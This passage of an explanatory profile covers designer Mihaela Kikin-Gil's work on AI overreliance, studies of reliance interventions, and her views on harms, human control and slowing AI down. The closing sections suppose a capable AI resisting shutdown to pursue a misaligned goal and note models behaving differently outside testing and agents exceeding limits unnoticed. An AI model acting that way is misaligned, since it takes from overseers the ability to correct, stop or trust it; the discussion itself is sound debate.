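- **The AI's mistakes.** The team finds out what kinds of mistakes occur, how often, and how hard they are to spot. It can measure error rates, collect user feedback, or use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. A low error rate doesn't settle the matter, since people may find rare mistakes harder to detect.
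- **The impact.** The team works out what happens if someone accepts a mistake. For the alert tool, an intruder could stay in the network for weeks.
- **The users.** People who are new to the task, know little about AI or trust it highly are more likely to overrely on it. A newly hired analyst may be all three.

The team then writes the news headline that might follow a failure. Microsoft's example is "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data".

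In the second part, designers, engineers and product managers choose interface measures to meet three goals, and UX researchers test them. The table applies the goals to the alert tool.

| Goal | Measures Microsoft suggests | In the alert tool | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create realistic mental models | Introductions, disclaimers, tooltips | A note that summaries can omit events | Ask analysts what the tool tends to get wrong |
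| Signal when to verify | Highlights on uncertain text, confirmation steps | A warning when some log entries are missing | See whether analysts stop to check |
| Facilitate verification | Sources and explanations that are easy to find | A link from each sentence to its log entry | Measure accuracy, time and satisfaction |

The three goals came from earlier research by some of the same people. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues derived them in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2025) from obstacles that had appeared in multiple studies. Kikin-Gil is not an author of that report, so the goals seem to have come from her colleagues.

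In one experiment covered by the 2024 review, Goyal and colleagues found that people agreed with 61% of an AI system's wrong answers. When people also saw background information from outside the system, they agreed with 47%, a useful but limited improvement.

In a study by Saunders and colleagues, which is closer to the alert example, people found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries when the AI also criticised its own work. The drawback was that seeing more of the flaws lowered their opinion of the summaries.

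Highlighting uncertain text had mixed results. Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted words the model had given a low probability, which more than doubled the accuracy of people researching cars when the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried the same method with programmers and found no significant benefit, but highlighting the code that programmers would probably need to edit worked better. A security analyst may likewise benefit more from a warning about a missing log entry than from highlighted low-probability words.

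Microsoft warns that many of these measures can backfire. An incorrect explanation can still increase trust, and people may trust an answer more just because it has sources. Microsoft says in the guide that overreliance "isn't a solved problem" and tells teams to test each measure with users.

### Whether interface measures work, and what they cost

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2025, reports the most direct test, an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after receiving advice from the language model GPT-4o, some of which was wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

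The researchers randomly assigned people to plain advice or to one of three altered versions. One had a disclaimer that encouraged people to check the advice. Another highlighted uncertain words. The third gave guidance but not the answer, which people had to work out.

The altered versions reduced overreliance, but generally by making people rely less on all advice, good or bad. Only the disclaimer helped people distinguish good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice. Withholding the answer helped people stick with their own correct judgements but made them significantly slower.

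The participants were online and solved unfamiliar puzzles, so the results may not apply to trained analysts. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An analyst who reads the summary first has no answer of their own to compare it with, and might overrely on it more.

In another 2025 experiment, with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how the details of an answer affect people's reliance on it (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). They found that explanations made people rely more on incorrect answers as well as correct ones, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

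This result is in tension with Guideline 11, which calls for explanations and was the most popular guideline in the surveys by Li and colleagues. People can like a feature that makes them worse at catching errors. For the alert tool, the result suggests that links to the logs are better than a paragraph about the AI's reasoning.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports comments from people who used an AI system to answer medical questions and had links and a search tool to check its answers. Many treated the AI's answer as a starting point, but one participant trusted the explanations and "did not feel the need to do further verifications".

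Cognitive forcing uses interface features, such as a delay or a confirmation step, to make people stop and think. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, lists it among the few measures with positive effects and finds that several others had neutral or negative ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that cognitive forcing often reduces usability and satisfaction. An analyst who has to confirm every summary may soon click through without reading.

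The time a measure takes depends mainly on whether it directs people to the right cases. Suppose a general warning leads the analyst's team to check one summary in five at random. In a month, the team would make 200 checks, spend about 17 hours on them and catch two of the ten errors. If a more specific warning led the team to check half of the wrong summaries and only 5% of the right ones, the team would catch five errors with about 55 checks, in less than five hours.

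## What she argues in public about AI

Kikin-Gil has become more critical of the AI industry. In 2017 she joked about machines taking over and invited designers to enjoy the technology. By 2025 she wanted the industry to slow down, though she told the Institute of Design that she was "not against AI at all".

### Early talks and essays

Kikin-Gil gave her earliest known talk on AI at a University of Washington seminar on 26 July 2017 (Kikin-Gil, 2017). In the abstract she joked that AI was "coming to get us" and that the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence, was just around the corner. Everyone would then lose their jobs, she wrote, but in the meantime designers and AI could have fun together. She reused the abstract almost unchanged for her February 2018 conference talk, "Humanity-centered design".

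By July 2021 she had also published three essays, which uxWaterloo listed without dates. Like the early talks, "AI ♥ Design" is about how AI can help in the design process. "Humanity-Centered Design", on Microsoft's design blog, shares its title with the 2018 talk but is about how ethics will change the conversation about AI. If the essay came later, she kept the phrase while her interest moved from how AI could help designers to how it could affect everyone else.

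Her essay "The rise of the Demigod designer" begins with God creating the world with a word, then turns to recent developments in AI. She had probably published it by August 2020, because TEALEAVES, in *The Design of Everyday AI Things* (2020), recommended it as reading for a panel with her that month. The comparison would suit software that makes a picture or a web page from a short description.

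Human-centered design starts from the needs of the people who use a product. Humanity-centered design extends this approach to whole populations and ecosystems over the long term. In *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, Gorichanaz (2024) praised the intention but found current versions of the idea incoherent, which leaves designers unsure how to apply it.

A navigation app might save each driver four minutes by sending traffic down a quiet street. A human-centred designer can test whether drivers like the route, but a humanity-centred designer also has to weigh the noise for residents and the effect on the city in 20 years. There is no agreed way to compare a driver's four minutes with a resident's sleep, so the designer may end up deciding for everyone, which is also a kind of hubris. Gorichanaz was criticising the concept in general, but the problem is relevant to Kikin-Gil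 because her Institute of Design biography still describes her work as "humanity-centered practices".

### Present harms and killer robots

In *Behind every great AI there's a great Human*, a talk in Turin in June 2021, she urged designers to start practising responsible AI immediately. According to Pedro, she told uxWaterloo's online meetup a month later that she feared "we're going to die by neglect" rather than be killed by "big bad robots", because harmful things were already happening and nobody was stopping them.

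Pedro gives three cases of the kind she had in mind:

- The journalist Gillian Brockell kept seeing advertisements about newborn babies after her pregnancy ended in a stillbirth.
- A Michigan man faced a false accusation of a crime because of faulty facial recognition software.
- The technology in some self-driving cars failed to recognise pedestrians with dark skin.

Neglect fairly describes all three, but they need different remedies. The advertising software may have worked exactly as its makers intended. It correctly identified Brockell as pregnant, but nobody had planned for a pregnancy that ends in loss. An easy way to tell every advertiser to stop would help more here than better predictions.

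The pedestrian case is a fault in the model, and an average can hide it. Suppose a detector misses 1% of light-skinned pedestrians and 5% of dark-skinned ones, and one test image in ten shows a dark-skinned person. The overall miss rate is 1.4%, close to the rate for light-skinned pedestrians. A team will find the gap only if it measures the two groups separately.

Kikin-Gil also cited Gender Shades, a project by the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini, which found that some facial recognition software could not recognise Black women's faces. Developers then worked on their algorithms, but she warned that the problem was not that simple. The Michigan case suggests one reason. Even a much better system will sometimes match the wrong face, and an innocent person is then safe only if the police treat the match as a lead to check. Trusting the match without checking it is an example of overreliance,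 a problem she later worked on at Microsoft.

To show that such problems were widespread, she quoted a 2019 survey by the Capgemini Research Institute, in which nearly 90% of companies had encountered ethical issues from using AI. The figure supports her claim but doesn't measure how serious the problems were. Her three cases are more persuasive on that point because each has an identifiable victim.

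### Designing for being wrong

Kikin-Gil discussed AI in an interview on Design Thinking 101, released on 14 February 2023. According to the interview's notes, she talked about "synthetic creativity", the importance of good prompts for AI-generated art, and whether designers would stay relevant. She also talked about AI as a matter of probability and about "designing for being wrong".

A language model produces text that is probable given its training and the request, so the same process can produce both true and false sentences, even when the model is working normally.

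Kikin-Gil said on a panel at the Shapeshift Summit on 29 May 2025 that product teams usually plan for the "vanilla scenario", in which the product works and everyone retires rich. She wants them to assume that things will go wrong, minimize the damage beforehand, and have a plan B ready. Design Observer published the panel discussion.

A plan B works well if someone notices the failure and can undo it. A company can withdraw an upsetting advertisement and apologise. A court can clear a falsely accused man, although he has already been through the accusation. Nobody can reverse a fatal crash. Most of the protection against the worst harms therefore has to come before release, and can include deciding not to release the product.

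### Hubris and the decision to build

On the panel, Kikin-Gil blamed some bad decisions on "techno hubris", the belief that because nobody has done something before, "we must do it, no matter what". She was more forgiving of academics, whose aim is new knowledge. She argued that once the knowledge exists, people still have to choose what to do with it.

She therefore argued that designers have two jobs. The first is to ask what a company should make, including whether the product suits its purpose and whether the intent behind it is right. The second is to ask how to make it well, using principles and guidelines. She argues that the second should begin only after an analysis of possible harms has settled whether to release the product.

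Asking customers what they want may not be enough. Liz Danzico, a design vice-president at Microsoft AI who was also on the panel, described a study of 1,000 people. Over 60% wanted some AI in their search engine and over 25% did not. Further questions showed that people didn't really understand what AI in search meant, so a team could cite the 60% as demand for almost any feature.

Hubris also only partly explains haste, since even a company with a modest chief executive may rush because its rivals are rushing. An audience member raised a related problem by asking what happens if the ethical choice conflicts with shareholder value. Kikin-Gil said she couldn't give specific examples, but that her colleagues look into problems and try to find the right solution. She admitted this was "not a direct response".

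The question was a good test of her argument, and she left it largely unanswered. A review process can improve many products without ever stopping one that would make money. Ellie Kemery, who leads AI user research at the business software company SAP, said her position was easier because SAP is based in the EU and must meet a high legal standard. Kemery's answer suggests that law can do some of what Kikin-Gil asks of designers, since a company gives up less by refusing to build a product its competitors can't sell either.

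In her interview with the Institute of Design the next day, Kikin-Gil called Microsoft "one of those companies that actually care". She pointed to the growth of its responsible AI programmes and added that nothing is perfect. Her opinion is informed by working there, but she is also judging her own employer, and larger programmes don't by themselves show that products do less harm.

### The people behind the data

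Kikin-Gil's harshest criticism on the panel was about how companies make AI. People talk about its magic, she said, but "this magic is built on a lot of exploitation". She asked how companies gather their data, whom the data represents, and who does the tedious work of preparing it for large language models. In her view, these workers get barely any acknowledgment or pay.

She named no company, country or wage, so her remarks don't establish how widespread the exploitation is. The criticism could also apply to Microsoft, but she didn't discuss how it treats the people who prepare its data.

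Kikin-Gil's complaint was about data workers' recognition and pay, which companies can improve while keeping the jobs. The argument that these workers would be worse off without the income would be a strong reply to a demand that companies stop using them, but it doesn't answer her complaint.

Her point also shows a limit of reviewing products by their effect on users. A tool could summarise security alerts accurately, give clear warnings and link to every log entry, and still have been trained on examples labelled by badly paid people. To find that out, a reviewer would have to ask where the data came from before looking at the interface.

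### Human in control

Many companies and some regulators want a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves some of an AI system's steps. Kikin-Gil prefers "human in control", meaning that people lead the work and the AI supports it. On the panel she mocked the older phrase by imagining people thanking a "great AI" for keeping them in the loop while it did the important things.

She conceded to the Institute of Design that the difference is semantic, but it can matter in practice. Suppose an office clerk has an hour a day to approve 200 customer emails written by an AI assistant, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The clerk is in the loop, but has no time to check, for example, whether a van is free on Thursday. To be in control, the clerk would need to decide which requests the assistant may handle, see what information it used, and be able to stop it.

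Kikin-Gil also worries about whether the work left for people is worth doing. She used to be excited by the metaphor of the centaur, half human and half horse, for a person and an AI achieving more together. The person would be a curator with taste and intent, and the AI would do the rest. In many products, she said, the person has instead become a quality inspector who answers "yes, no, yes, no". AI is also taking over some of the enjoyable parts of jobs as it improves.

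A curator decides what the work is for and can send the AI in another direction, while an inspector can only accept or reject. This difference is easy to lose because both choose among things a machine has made. A company could turn curators into inspectors just by raising the number of items they have to approve each day.

Kikin-Gil's phrase covers both control and satisfaction, but a company could give its staff control and still leave them bored. The clerk could set excellent rules for the assistant and have full power to stop it, then spend the day watching it write.

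Kemery and Danzico were more hopeful. Kemery agreed that many people like their work, and proposed finding out which parts fulfil them and automating the rest. She added that what gives someone dignity is very personal, which makes it difficult to do this in a product for thousands of employees.

Danzico thought automation might let people see connections they had missed. Kikin-Gil liked the idea "as a vision", and Danzico agreed that they were nowhere near it yet. At Microsoft, a team that used to design only part of an advertising experience could now build all of it in a one-day workshop. The workshop is evidence that AI can make a designer's job broader. But other people used to do the rest of that work, and they may not feel that their own jobs have expanded.

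### Agents and the limits of oversight

The moderator, Kevin Bethune, asked the panel about AI agents, and Kemery answered. She was optimistic about groups of specialised agents, provided that the agent dealing with the user shows which others took part and how they reached the result. Kikin-Gil said nothing about agents on the panel and didn't discuss them directly in her interview the next day.

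Agents make her objection to the human in the loop more pressing. In June 2026, the AI newsletter Turing Post gave an example from software development. If agents write the code and other agents review it, the work may take two hours, and a three-day human review begins to look absurd. Agents working around the clock at that pace would finish another 36 pieces of work during that review. The company could rush the reviewers, which would put them in the position of the clerk with 18 seconds, or give up most of the speed it wanted.

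It would be better for people to make more of their decisions before the work starts. They could let agents change a test version of a program freely but require approval before anything reaches customers. This fits "human in control" well, because a person can set the limits without watching every step.

It works only if the agents stay within the limits and people can tell when they don't. Both become harder to ensure as agents improve. A reviewer who understands a program less well than the agent that wrote it may approve a change without seeing its consequences. Kikin-Gil's phrase describes what people should want, but she hasn't explained how they could keep control of a system that outperforms them.

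Human control was also missing from Microsoft's six AI principles at the time. On the panel, Kikin-Gil was trying to remember the last one when Danzico suggested "Human in control?" Kikin-Gil said it wasn't one of them. Bethune thought it should be, and Kikin-Gil replied that it could be.

### Whether to slow down

Kikin-Gil told the Institute of Design that she was among those who say "let's slow down and have a look". She compared the AI she would like to the slow food movement, which treats a meal as something to enjoy with others. At present, she said, "we're going to McDonald's and it's way too soon".

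David McGaw, a design strategist at Google DeepMind who spoke in a personal capacity on the same podcast, thought design itself had to speed up. User research that once took two or three months might now have to happen in a week. He advised designers to learn by trying the tools, for example by letting AI write a first summary of interviews while they looked for the odd remarks it would miss, but he warned against relying on AI too much.

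McGaw is right that if a company will release a product next month anyway, a week of research can improve it and a three-month study will arrive too late. But he takes the release date as given, and Kikin-Gil wants to question it.

Delay also has downsides, which she didn't weigh in either 2025 appearance. McGaw mentioned DeepMind's work on protein folding. If a tool like that helps researchers find a treatment a year sooner, holding the tool back for a year harms patients who needed the treatment, while holding back a tool that writes advertisements mostly costs its owner some sales. A sensible pace would depend on what the product is for and how bad its failures could be.

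On the podcast, Ruth Schmidt, a professor of behavioural design, distinguished positive friction, which makes people pause and think, from "sludge", which is needless difficulty, such as having to post a printed letter to cancel a gym membership. A month's delay is positive friction if it is spent testing whether security analysts notice a missing log entry, but sludge if it is spent waiting for a manager's signature, which makes nobody safer.

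The hardest problem is competition, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one, leaving the public with the riskier product. Kikin-Gil said she understood the business reality and that the conversation was not about "one company or one country or one continent". That implies some kind of collective agreement or law, but she didn't propose one.

### Catastrophic risk

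Kikin-Gil has barely addressed catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could kill huge numbers of people or permanently escape human control. She joked about the singularity in 2017 and 2018 and dismissed killer robots in 2021. She didn't discuss the subject in the 2025 panel or interview, and it isn't among the listed topics of her 2023 podcast.

A very capable AI system could pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, and resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching the goal. This worry is more serious than the easily dismissed one about killer robots, and it requires neither a robot body nor malice. Even a small chance of such a system could matter a great deal. If an event had a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives.

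A defender of her position could answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, while Brockell and the man in Michigan are real people whom companies could have helped. This is a good reason to keep working on present harms, but a weaker one for ignoring the larger risk, since the chance could also be higher.

Much of what she recommends would help with both dangerous and unfair behaviour, because teams that look for harms before release, keep watching afterwards and are willing to stop will catch some of each. Her warning about neglect also applies to catastrophic risk, since a company could overlook signs that a system is escaping control just as it overlooked grieving parents.

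But her approach relies heavily on learning from mistakes, and a catastrophe might leave no chance to learn. Testing a model beforehand is also less reassuring if it behaves differently once people use it. UW Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026), a profile of Steph Ballard, opens by observing that some increasingly capable models are beginning to behave unpredictably outside testing. Kikin-Gil's 2021 priorities made sense for designers whose products were already misidentifying people, but they are harder to defend as a general ranking of AI's dangers in 2026.
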